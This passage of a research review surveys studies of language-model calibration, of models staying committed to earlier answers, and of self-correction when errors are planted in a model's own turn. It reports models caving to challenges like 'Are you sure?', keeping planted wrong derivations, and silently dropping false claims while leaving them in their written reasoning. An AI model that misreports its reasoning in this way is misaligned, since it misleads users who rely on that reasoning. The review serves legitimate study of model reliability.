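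They found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence, and concluded that length did not cause the rise. This is weak evidence, since harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning. Their masking experiment is more convincing. In 3,900 cases where the reasoning mentioned the model's final answer, they masked every mention and recomputed the probability of that same answer. Because the answer was fixed, accuracy could not change.

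Answer-token probability was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the model's full reasoning was visible, scoring 0.14. Masking the mentions of the answer in that reasoning raised the score to 0.48, close to the 0.50 obtained without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. So on these questions, which mostly tested knowledge about pictured objects, the ranking got worse largely because the answer appeared in the reasoning.

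Masking had a much weaker effect on visual maths. It raised the score from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning, so it recovered only about a fifth of the loss. This is still compatible with the explanation, because reasoning can determine an answer without stating it. For example, a line that ends "18 − 6 =" makes "12" almost certain. But masking cannot show how much of the remaining loss arises this way.

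### Does longer reasoning lock in the first guess?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes a lock-in theory, with a proof sketch, to explain why confidence rises while accuracy levels off. Everything the model writes after its first hypothesis depends on that hypothesis, and text supporting it makes more supporting text likely. The proof sketch assumes that confidence increases with the share of the text that supports the hypothesis, so confidence rises as the reasoning gets longer. Under this theory, whether the final answer is right depends only on whether the first hypothesis was right.

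The last step of the proof rules out self-correction by assuming that nothing the model writes can replace its first hypothesis. Under that assumption, more reasoning cannot make the model more accurate. The proof does not show how often models do replace their first hypothesis, which is the question here. The paper acknowledges that real models can revise their hypotheses partway through.

Its own data suggest that they often do. Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 74% with the most reasoning. Its average stated confidence, calculated from the reported figures, rose only from 0.95 to 0.98. Overall, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.49 to 0.25, although the theory predicts that it will eventually widen. The gap did widen from 0.25 to 0.34 between light and medium reasoning, when accuracy fell, but then narrowed again.

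The data are too weak to settle much either way. There were only 47 questions, all designed as traps, and only 42% of the replies were usable. The reported calibration errors, 0.015 to 0.104, are also impossibly low if they cover the same replies as the gaps of 0.25 to 0.49, because calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. The paper's main empirical claim, that calibration was worst after light reasoning, relies on these calibration errors.

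### Stated confidence often becomes more accurate

Models can be very confident in wrong answers that they have never explained. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. On one set of questions, the models' calibration errors were 0.49 and 0.57. High confidence in a wrong answer that a model has explained is therefore not evidence that the explanation raised its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes overconfidence to the later stages of training, because models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than their base models.

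Recent evidence suggests that working through a problem usually improves a model's calibration. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to estimate their chance of success before solving a problem, and then to rate the answer they had given. Both ratings apply to the same answer, so better answers cannot explain any improvement. Calibration error was generally lower for the second rating, though often only slightly. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.38 to 0.29 on logic problems and from 0.20 to 0.19 on factual questions.

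Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most on maths, where its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Before it attempted the problems, its confidence did not indicate which ones it would get right. But its calibration error on factual questions rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08, and its AUROC on logic problems fell from 0.77 to 0.70, even though its calibration on them improved. Kale compared ratings made before and after a whole attempt, so the improvement might come from seeing the answer, from the reasoning or from both. An explanation could still make the second rating worse than it would be after a bare answer.

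Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with many correct solutions, such as listing every timetable that satisfies a set of constraints. They compared a model's stated confidence with the share of all valid solutions it found. A model that found a tenth of the timetables and reported 90% confidence would be overconfident by 80 percentage points. With short reasoning, the calibration error on timetables was above 0.78 in all three model families tested. Long reasoning reduced it by at least 18% in each family, and to below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

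Two of the three comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, which differed in more than the length of their reasoning. Guan and colleagues also stopped the longer reasoning at successive points, which is a fairer test. As the models reflected for longer, they found more of the solutions and their confidence fell. But finding one timetable does not rule out others, so this kind of task gives a model an obvious reason to keep looking, which a question with a single answer may not.

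*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families on six sets of single-answer questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be too high, because the published results for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

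On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart. Their accuracy was almost the same, so better answers do not explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at regular intervals and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as they went on. The ordinary models' confidence usually showed no clear trend, and in a few cases it became less accurate.

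In their most relevant experiment, they had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from one reasoning model's text, leaving only what directly supported the final answer. The reasoning model then gave its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning in the context | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
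| Full reasoning | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.491 | 0.195 |
| Only the supporting text | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.457 | 0.359 |

Removing the doubts and alternatives from the reasoning barely affected accuracy but made calibration much worse, about as bad as with no reasoning at all. So the supporting reasons that remained did not add much overconfidence of their own, but they no longer kept the model's confidence in check as the full reasoning had. This helps reconcile the findings, since reasoning that explores alternatives can make stated confidence more accurate, while a short argument for one answer may leave it as inflated as before.

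### Explanations written after the answer

An explanation written after an answer can affect only the model's later answers and confidence ratings. None of these studies measures confidence in the same wrong answer with and without such an explanation. Fu et al. and Yoon et al. put the reasoning before the answer, and Kale never shows the model its answer without the rest of its solution.

The closest thing to such a test is a small experiment by Welch and colleagues. They had Qwen3-VL 8B reason about and answer each of 200 visual maths questions over several rounds, keeping all the earlier reasoning and answers in the context. The first answers carried some uncertainty, but from the second round on, the model gave its answers a probability close to 1. Welch and colleagues attribute this to repetition rather than any gain in accuracy.

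By the second round, the context already included the first rationale, as it would include an explanation written after an answer. But it also included the first answer, and seeing an earlier answer can by itself raise a model's confidence in it. The model also wrote new reasoning before each new answer, which could raise the probability as it does in a single run. No condition kept the earlier answers and deleted the reasons, so we can't tell how much the old reasons contributed.

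The best available hint about stated confidence comes from the one-sided reasoning in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, since an explanation written to defend an answer will often be one-sided too. If such reasoning had the same effect when placed after the answer, it would do little to help the model detect a mistake, but it would not make the model much more overconfident than the answer alone does.

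## Which holds a model to a wrong answer, the answer or the reasons it gave?

Either can hold a model to a wrong answer. A model becomes much less likely to change an answer when it can see that it gave that answer, even without reasons. Written reasons usually make the model even less likely to change it, but researchers have not cleanly separated the effect of the argument in those reasons from the effects of their length and format.

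### Showing a model its bare answer

In their latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues showed models their first answer, without reasons, in some trials and hid it in others before asking for a final answer. The models also received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026.

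Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could, a difference that depended on the advice it received.

| Advice | Changed its answer: first answer hidden | Changed its answer: first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed with the first answer | almost 0% | 0% |

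The trials without advice come closest to intrinsic self-correction. (Their 12% follows from the overall average and the other two rows.) The software sampled answers from Gemma's probabilities, so when the first answer was hidden, some answers changed by chance, mostly those in which Gemma had little confidence. When Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed it, so its correction rate was 0 and its retention rate was 1. Gemma gets about 76% of such questions right, so most of the answers it kept were correct.

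Other models also changed their answers less often when they could see them. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 42.6% when they were hidden and 18.1% when they were visible, averaged over all kinds of advice. But seeing its answer did little to help GPT-4o resist an adviser who disagreed. In that case, it changed 87.9% of its hidden answers and 83.8% of its visible ones.

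### What an ideal observer would have believed

To judge whether the model's confidence was reasonable, the researchers compared it with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. This is a calculation that starts from the model's initial confidence in its answer and updates it by the rules of probability. Let *p* be that initial confidence and *q* the adviser's stated accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the ideal confidence in the first answer becomes

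p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The ideal confidence is then 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. If the same adviser agrees, the ideal confidence rises to 90%. Without advice, it stays at 80%.

Seeing its own earlier answer gives the model no new information about the city, so it should not affect the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the model's answer-token probabilities to match its accuracy as closely as possible, then measured the average gap between its final confidence and that of an ideal observer. Without advice, Gemma's confidence differed from the ideal by 0.001 when its earlier answer was hidden, but was 0.210 too high when the answer was visible. GPT-4o's confidence was 0.154 below the ideal with the answer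 hidden and 0.136 above it with the answer visible.

Inflated confidence may affect whether a model declines to answer, as well as whether it revises. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) directly strengthened or weakened a confidence signal inside a model. The model declined to answer less often when they strengthened the signal and more often when they weakened it. A model that has become too sure of an answer by seeing it may therefore be less likely to decline to answer when it doesn't know.

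Gemma made the opposite mistake when an adviser disagreed. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's. In the example above, where the ideal fall is from 0.80 to 0.63, a fall 2.58 times as large would take Gemma's confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch to the other answer. Gemma hardly overreacted to advice that agreed with it, with a ratio of 1.10. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched in most trials where its initial confidence was below about 0.77.

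The two mistakes partly cancel. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma was 0.300 less confident than the ideal observer if its first answer was hidden, but only 0.086 more confident if it was visible. This may help explain why models abandon so many right answers when asked "Are you sure?" but keep so many wrong ones when nothing suggests a mistake.

### Copying, context and ownership

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its earlier answer just by copying the letter, without considering the question again. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it always gets right, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own right ones, so it must have processed the question again. It still kept a quarter of the planted errors, but those trials also included advice, some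 of which may have backed the error.

Another possibility is that models rely more on whatever is in their context than on what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put the latitudes of 400 of them in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the context. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when that answer was in the context (17.2%) as when it was not (33.2%).

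They then told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. Gemma now changed the answer about as often when the answer was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). They conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. This fits the finding in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given Gemma a reason to ignore that model's answer.

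An answer given without reasons can affect a model's answer to a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), researchers placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn and measured how far it shifted the odds of "Yes" and "No" on a second question. The first answer had an effect even though the conversation included no request for consistency. The researchers removed at least 86% of this effect by altering the models' internal activations, and 16 of 19 models still gave the same answers as before to at least 90% of questions asked on their own.

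### Kinder readings of the chosen option

In people, choice-supportive bias often appears as a more favourable view of whatever they chose. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested 19 models for this bias. Each model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random, and gave its reasons. The researchers then told the model which candidate had won and had it describe what the neutral traits suggested about each candidate. GPT-4o scored these descriptions from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

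Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's favourably or neutrally. In one comparison, the chosen candidate scored 2.3 and the rejected one −1.6. Changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the prompt widened the gap, with scores of 3.5 and −2.3. The 284 people who did the same task were also strongly biased, with average scores of 2.1 and −2.2, and many of the models were less biased than they were.

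The bias also appeared in a memory test in which seventeen models chose between pairs of options and then had to say which features belonged to which option. The features were still in the context, so the models could have looked them up. Most models were better at assigning good features to the option they had chosen than to the one they had rejected. GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option, which seems more like a general bias towards linking features to their choice than a bias towards making it look good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias in this test.

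These results make it plausible that making a choice affects how a model later judges the evidence. They don't show whether the choice itself causes this effect, because the model that made the choice also explained it in every version of the experiment.

### Adding reasons to a verdict

Huang and Zhang compared answers with and without reasons. They gave models 240 short moral stories, such as one in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Each model answered each story 21 times, which showed how often it gave each verdict with no earlier verdict to influence it.

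Suppose a model answers "acceptable" in 16 of the 21 runs and "wrong" in the other five. The experimenters plant "wrong" in its earlier turn, as though the model had just given that answer, and ask it for a final answer. If the planted answer had no effect, the model would answer "acceptable" 76% of the time. If it does so less often, the planted answer is making it more likely to stick with "wrong".

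The experimenters planted either a bare verdict or a verdict with a rationale, and nobody objected to the verdict. The same model had written each rationale to support a verdict the experimenters had picked, so these texts are close to rationalizations. Each rationale was either the model's usual length or twice that. The results below cover nine models and 321 model-story pairs. In every pair, the planted verdict was the one the model gave less often.

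| Text in the model's earlier turn | Returned to its usual verdict | Share of the expected changes that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer (expected rate) | 79% | 1.00 |
| Bare verdict | 42% | 0.53 |
| Verdict with a rationale | 31% | 0.40 |
| Verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% | 0.37 |

The verdict alone prevented about 37 changes per 100 trials, and adding the rationale prevented another 10 or 11. The verdict therefore accounted for more than three quarters of their combined effect. Doubling the rationale's length prevented about two more changes per 100 trials.

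A moral verdict that a model seldom gives is not necessarily a mistake, so it is only an analogy for a wrong answer. The proportions may also differ on other tasks. A model can recalculate a sum, but rereading a two-line moral story may give it little new information, so its earlier verdict might matter more.

The particular reasons seemed to matter little. Huang and Zhang replaced a model's response with another of its responses that reached the same usual verdict but could justify it in different words. The two responses held the model to the verdict about equally well, and the largest difference across 30 such comparisons was 4.6 percentage points.

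### Resisting an objection

The rationales had much less effect when a user objected. In some trials, the user said something like "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" before asking for the final answer. Huang and Zhang measured how much more often the model changed its answer in these trials than in otherwise identical ones without the objection.

For verdicts that the models usually gave, adding a rationale to the bare verdict reduced this effect by only 3.1 points on average. Four of the nine models hardly gave way even with a bare verdict, so there was little for a rationale to reduce. In the other five, the reduction was 6.3 points. The rationale seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more likely to give way.

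GPT-4o showed the same split in the latitude experiment. Seeing its own answer stopped it from changing that answer unprompted, but did little to stop it from changing the answer after disagreement. A study that tested only how a model responds to objections could therefore miss most of the effect of seeing the answer.

### Length, form and argument

To separate the effect of a rationale's argument from that of its length and form, Huang and Zhang replaced the rationale with filler of the same length and left the verdict in place. The filler contained a statement that the model had deliberated carefully, but no argument.

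In four Claude models, the filler protected the verdict against an objection almost as well as the real rationale did (a difference of 2.2 points), so most of the rationale's small protective effect came from its length and form. A second type of filler, which didn't claim that the work had been careful, gave 10 points less protection than the first under one of the two objections. The appearance of diligence can therefore matter too.

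In only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the real rationale did more than the plainer filler to keep the model from changing its verdict, by 14.2 points under the confident opinion and 6.5 under a milder objection. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the plainer filler did slightly better, but that filler was also more than twice as long as the rationale.

All these comparisons test whether a model keeps its answer after an objection. They don't show why a rationale prevented 10 or 11 more changes per 100 when nobody objected. The reason could have been its argument or just its length.

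Other evidence confirms that a model can become more committed without an argument. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and added one sentence saying that the action it currently favoured was correct. The average probability of that action rose from 0.757 to 0.989. A neutral sentence also changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases, so a comparison with no added text might not separate the effect of support from the effect of any interruption.

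### A derivation with one wrong step

Huang and Zhang also used an arithmetic task, where an answer can be plainly wrong. A program starts with two counters, x = 60 and y = 10. In each round, it adds y to x if x is even and subtracts y if x is odd. It then replaces x with its remainder after division by 139 and raises y by one, resetting y to 6 when it passes 22. The model must say whether x is above or below a threshold after a given number of rounds. There are only two possible answers, so changing a wrong one always corrects it.

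The first values of x after the start are 70, 81 and 69. Suppose a derivation makes one mistake and gives 80 instead of 81. Since 80 is even, the next step adds 12 instead of subtracting it, giving 92 instead of 69. Even if every later step follows the rules, the derivation can end on the wrong side of the threshold.

For 19 problems, the experimenters planted a derivation with one such slip in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn. For comparison, they planted only the wrong final value and verdict. The table shows how often the model corrected the error in each case. The two approximate figures are calculated from the differences that Huang and Zhang report.

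| What followed the planted answer | Wrong value and verdict only | Full derivation with one slip |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the final answer | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| The same request after "I don't think your answer is right." | about 97% | 57% |
| The same request after "Are you sure?" | about 90% | 38% |

With no challenge, Sonnet corrected 11.3% of the bare wrong answers and 0.3% of those with a derivation, so entrenchment, as defined earlier, was 0.11. It could not have exceeded 0.113 because Sonnet corrected so few of the bare answers.

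Huang and Zhang subtract these unprompted corrections before comparing the challenges. After the subtraction, the derivation reduced the effect of "I don't think your answer is right" by 29 points (95% interval 10 to 48) and that of "Are you sure?" by 41 points (95% interval 21 to 58). Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few problems.

The replies suggest that a derivation may preserve an error more by leading the model to spot-check the work than by persuading it. When Sonnet had only a final value, it recalculated the whole sequence. When the researchers planted a correct derivation, it usually checked a few rounds and kept the answer. If it checks a faulty derivation the same way, it can easily miss the one bad round. Sonnet identified the faulty round or its true value in 39% of the replies the researchers sampled, and whenever it did, it corrected the answer.

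The derivation's correctness still mattered a great deal. Sonnet abandoned planted correct derivations in only 6% and 4% of replies to the two challenges, compared with 57% and 38% for faulty ones, so it was not responding only to a derivation's length or appearance.

As with the moral verdicts, some of the models' persistence required no argument. When the planted answer was correct, adding the final value of x to a bare verdict reduced unprompted changes from 13.3% to 2.4%, even though it added little length and no argument. Also for correct answers, filler that claimed the work had been checked gave a third of the protection that the derivation did against a confident opinion, and about three quarters against "I don't think your answer is right". Huang and Zhang report no matching comparison with filler for wrong answers, so length might explain some of the protection that the faulty derivations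 gave.

The results vary between models. On six new versions of the program, the faulty derivation again protected the error in Sonnet, by 32 to 48 points depending on the challenge. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the protection on the original problems was only 4 and 15 points. On the new versions it was 25 and 35 points under the same two challenges, but the pattern reversed when a user confidently stated the opposite answer. Haiku then gave up the wrong answer more readily if it had a derivation, by 20.5 points. (The original problems cannot confirm this reversal, because a wording error had turned the opposing opinion into an endorsement.)

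Planted derivations may also be harder for a model to give up than its own. Under the same kinds of challenge, Sonnet gave up its own wrong answers more readily than the planted ones. The planted derivations were complete and mechanical, while some of Sonnet's own wrong answers came from derivations that stopped partway and ended in a guess.

### Replaying a model's own wrong solution

Ni used solutions that a model had itself written before choosing a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its reasoning in two to four sentences and then chose one of four options. Ni focused on 100 questions that the model had answered correctly in three to five of seven trial runs, so it was often able to find the right answer.

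After a wrong first answer, the model tried again with its full solution, only its answer, or nothing from the first attempt in its context. In some trials, the context also included a note from "another participant" that gave the right answer, with or without a true argument for it. The correction rates follow.

| From the first attempt, the model saw | No note | Note naming the right answer | Note with a true argument |
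|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Its answer only | 29.6% | 43.9% | 89.7% |
| Its full reasoning and answer | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |

After reading the bare note, the model corrected 80.2% of its errors when it saw nothing from its first attempt, but 23.3% when it saw its full solution. Seeing the full solution also reduced corrections without any note, from 21.4% to 8.5%, which accounts for part of this gap. Ni subtracts those rates and finds that the solution reduced the effect of the note by 40 points. The 95% interval of 15 to 64 points excludes zero but leaves the size of the reduction uncertain.

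The model was much more likely to correct itself after reading a true argument than after getting only another participant's word. With a true argument, it corrected 71.4% of its errors, even with its full wrong solution in view. After Ni subtracts the rates at which the model corrected itself without a note, the estimated effect of showing the solution is only 7 percentage points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

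The bottom two rows come closest to testing the effect of the reasons. In both, the wrong answer was in the model's earlier turn and the request was the same. When that turn also included the reasoning, there were 21 fewer corrections per 100 errors without a note, 21 fewer after the bare note and 18 fewer after the true argument. The figure without a note is the closest these experiments come to the measure of entrenchment for errors that arose naturally. Ni does not report how precise these differences are, but the wide interval above suggests that they are uncertain.

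When there was no note, showing the model its reasoning affected right answers much less than wrong ones. The model changed 2.1% of its right answers to wrong ones when it saw its full solution and 3.7% when it saw only the answer. With the reasoning in view, it therefore kept fewer than two more right answers per 100 but corrected 21 fewer wrong ones per 100. This pattern would be expected if reasons entrench errors in particular, although the model lost few right answers even without seeing its reasoning. When a note gave a false argument for a wrong option, the reasoning protected right answers as well. The model abandoned 20.5% of them when it saw its full solution and 30.9% when it saw only its answer.

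Ni does not attribute any of this protection to reasoning itself. Cutting the solution down to its answer removed the argument, but it also made the text much shorter and changed its format. Ni's filler cannot separate the effects of these changes, because it also left out the answer.

The first row has limited use as a baseline. It suggests that, without a note, seeing its bare wrong answer made the model more likely to correct it (29.6% rather than 21.4%), contrary to what Kumaran and colleagues found. But the model was asked whether it wanted to keep or change its answer only when that answer was visible, and the wording may have encouraged a change. The 21.4% also comes from running nearly the same process twice with software that always chose the most probable token, so the second run usually repeated the first, with only small technical variations. Fresh random attempts would probably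 have been right more often, because the model had been right in about half of its trial runs.

After the bare note, seeing only the answer did reduce corrections, from 80.2% to 43.9%, and adding the reasoning reduced them further, to 23.3%. On these raw figures, the answer again accounts for more of the drop (36 points) than the reasoning does (21 points), though the change in the request may explain some of the answer's share.

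Ni also tested only one model. A second model that checked the answer key agreed with it on only 79 of the 100 questions, so some first answers counted as wrong may have been right. It is also unclear whether the solution had to be the model's own, because Ni detected no difference in how well the solution protected right answers when the same text was presented as another participant's.

### What each design can attribute to the reasons

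In all the experiments, models could stick to an answer even without reasons for it. Reasons appear to strengthen this effect. In all three comparisons where nobody objected to the answer, they prevented changes, by about 11 per 100 on the moral stories, 11 per 100 on the arithmetic problems and 21 per 100 in Ni's replays. Only Ni's replays involved mistakes that the model made by itself, and none of the comparisons tested whether equally long text without a persuasive argument would have the same effect.

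| Design | What the researchers varied | What it can attribute to the reasons | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues: latitudes | Whether the model saw its bare answer, and whose answer it was | Nothing, since there were no reasons | Whether reasons would have strengthened the hold |
| Zhuang and colleagues: candidates | Whether the prompt said that the model had made the choice | Nothing separately, since the choice always came with reasons | Whether the choice or the reasons coloured later judgments |
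| Huang and Zhang: moral stories | Bare verdict, rationale, longer rationale or filler | A modest extra hold without an objection, and little extra protection against one | Whether argument or length caused the extra hold, and whether it applies to factual errors |
| Huang and Zhang: arithmetic | Final value alone or a full derivation, correct or with one slip | Fewer corrections by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a faulty derivation supported the error | How much was due to length, and whether a model's natural reasoning has the same effect |
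| Ni: replayed solutions | Full solution, answer alone or nothing from the first attempt | Fewer corrections when the reasoning accompanied the wrong answer | Whether content, length or format was responsible, and whether other models behave alike |

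## Do models overlook an error because it is their own?

Models often fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. But this seems to depend more on where the error appears in the conversation than on who wrote it. Ordinary chat models get plenty of training in responding to other people's text and very little in reviewing their own. The effect is also much clearer for errors that experimenters insert than for mistakes that models make themselves.

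### The same error under different labels

Markers in a chat model's context assign each part of the conversation to a role. The user role contains what the person types, and the assistant role contains the model's replies. The system role contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and the tool role contains output from programs such as calculators. Some models also write their reasoning in a separately marked block before they reply.

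An experimenter can put "The answer is 3" after the assistant marker, and the model will continue as if it had written those words. Putting the same words in the user's message attributes them to someone else. However, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that in 9% to 35% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 could recognize inserted text that contradicted its usual preferences when asked.

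### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these labels to separate errors that a model can't correct from errors that it can correct but doesn't. One example gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected this error when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without comment.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 maths word problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 worked into the solution, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had really made. For each model, Tsui calculates

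blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from its own errors as often as from the user's has a blind spot of 0%, and one that recovers only from the user's errors has a blind spot of 100%. The average across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer after reading the error.

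| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Maths word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The gap between the first two columns can't be due to the model being unable to correct the errors, because the questions and errors are the same in both. The label could explain the gap, but so could the way the exchange is set up. A user who sends a question with a wrong answer seems to be inviting a reply, and the model starts a new turn to give one. When the error is in the model's own turn, nobody has asked for a check, and the answer may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the text's position, and makes no claim about authorship. The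 blind spot therefore measures whether a model checks its work unprompted, not how well it reviews an answer on request.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. People usually write "Wait" just before a second thought, so the word makes a correction likely to come next. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether "Wait" also leads models to abandon right answers.

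Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median example contained no words of this kind in five common sets of training examples for chat models, but 30 and 170 of them in two large sets of text written by reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model sets reduced Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by 76%. On the word problems, its accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own turn and fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message. The fall also made the blind spot slightly smaller. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn than with errors in a user's message.

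### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui also changed how two small models processed the error without changing the text. As a model reads, it represents the text so far as lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences between the two. Subtracting a multiple of this average from the model's activations shifts them towards what they would be if a user had made the error.

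A change of three times the average difference raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 25.8% on the word problems. A random change of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%. The difference calculated from the word problems also raised accuracy on the trivial questions, from 13.6% to 48.6%. Qwen2.5 7B improved less at the same strength, from 19.0% to 31.4% on the word problems.

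So the role affects whether these models correct an error, but it explains only part of the gap. Llama's accuracy was still far below the 65.2% it reached when the user made the error. "Wait" hardly shifted the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism.

### Mistakes the models really made

The blind spot found with inserted errors is weak evidence of how often models overlook errors in practice because they are their own. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65% of the errors inserted into word problems, but from only 4% of its own mistakes on another set of maths questions.

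The models could solve most of the word problems with inserted errors, whereas their own mistakes tend to be on questions that are hard for them. Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as the minimum share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. But any second attempt would probably have fixed a few, so even this small share may not all be due to the change of label.

### Naming an error without changing the answer

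In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the model did not object. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate results. In some trials, they repeated the claim before asking, as a user's message, a calculator's output or a "memory" in the system role. A separate model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

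The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased the rate of explicit rejection, and the most effective label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these ten results remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In the other two combinations, the models already rejected most of the false claims without an outside label.

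Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran several controls on maths problems with Qwen2.5 72B.

| What the model read after the claim in its reasoning | Explicitly rejected the claim |
|---|---|
| The request to audit its reasoning | 16.7% |
| A warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors | 3.3% |
| A warning that its arithmetic might be wrong | 0.0% |
| An instruction to restate its intermediate results and verify them | 23.3% |
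| A second copy of the claim in its reasoning, then the audit request | 23.3% |
| A copy in plain brackets, then the audit request | 33.3% |
| A copy between tags with no role, then the audit request | 40.0% |
| A copy in the system role with a nonsense tag, then the audit request | 30.0% |
| A copy in the system role tagged as "memory", then the audit request | 70.0% |

Repetition alone did little, and urging the model to distrust itself did no better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the role label lets the model single out a claim and reject it. But the nonsense tag had the same outside role as the "memory" tag and worked no better than plain brackets, so the word "memory" itself seems to have mattered a great deal.

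Scrutiny also varied among outside sources. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the claim in 87% of trials when it came from "memory" and 60% when it came from a user, but only 3% when it came from a calculator.

These large changes in what the models reported barely affected their final answers. When the claim appeared only in its reasoning, Qwen explicitly rejected it in 16.7% of trials but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. With the "memory" label, those figures rose to 70.0% and 80.0%. The same label raised Llama's explicit rejections from 0% to 86.7%, while its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the eight changes in accuracy that Chen and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

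The models often recalculated the result and dropped the false claim without saying so. This matters to anyone who relies on the written reasoning, because the error is still in it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite an error inserted in their reasoning.

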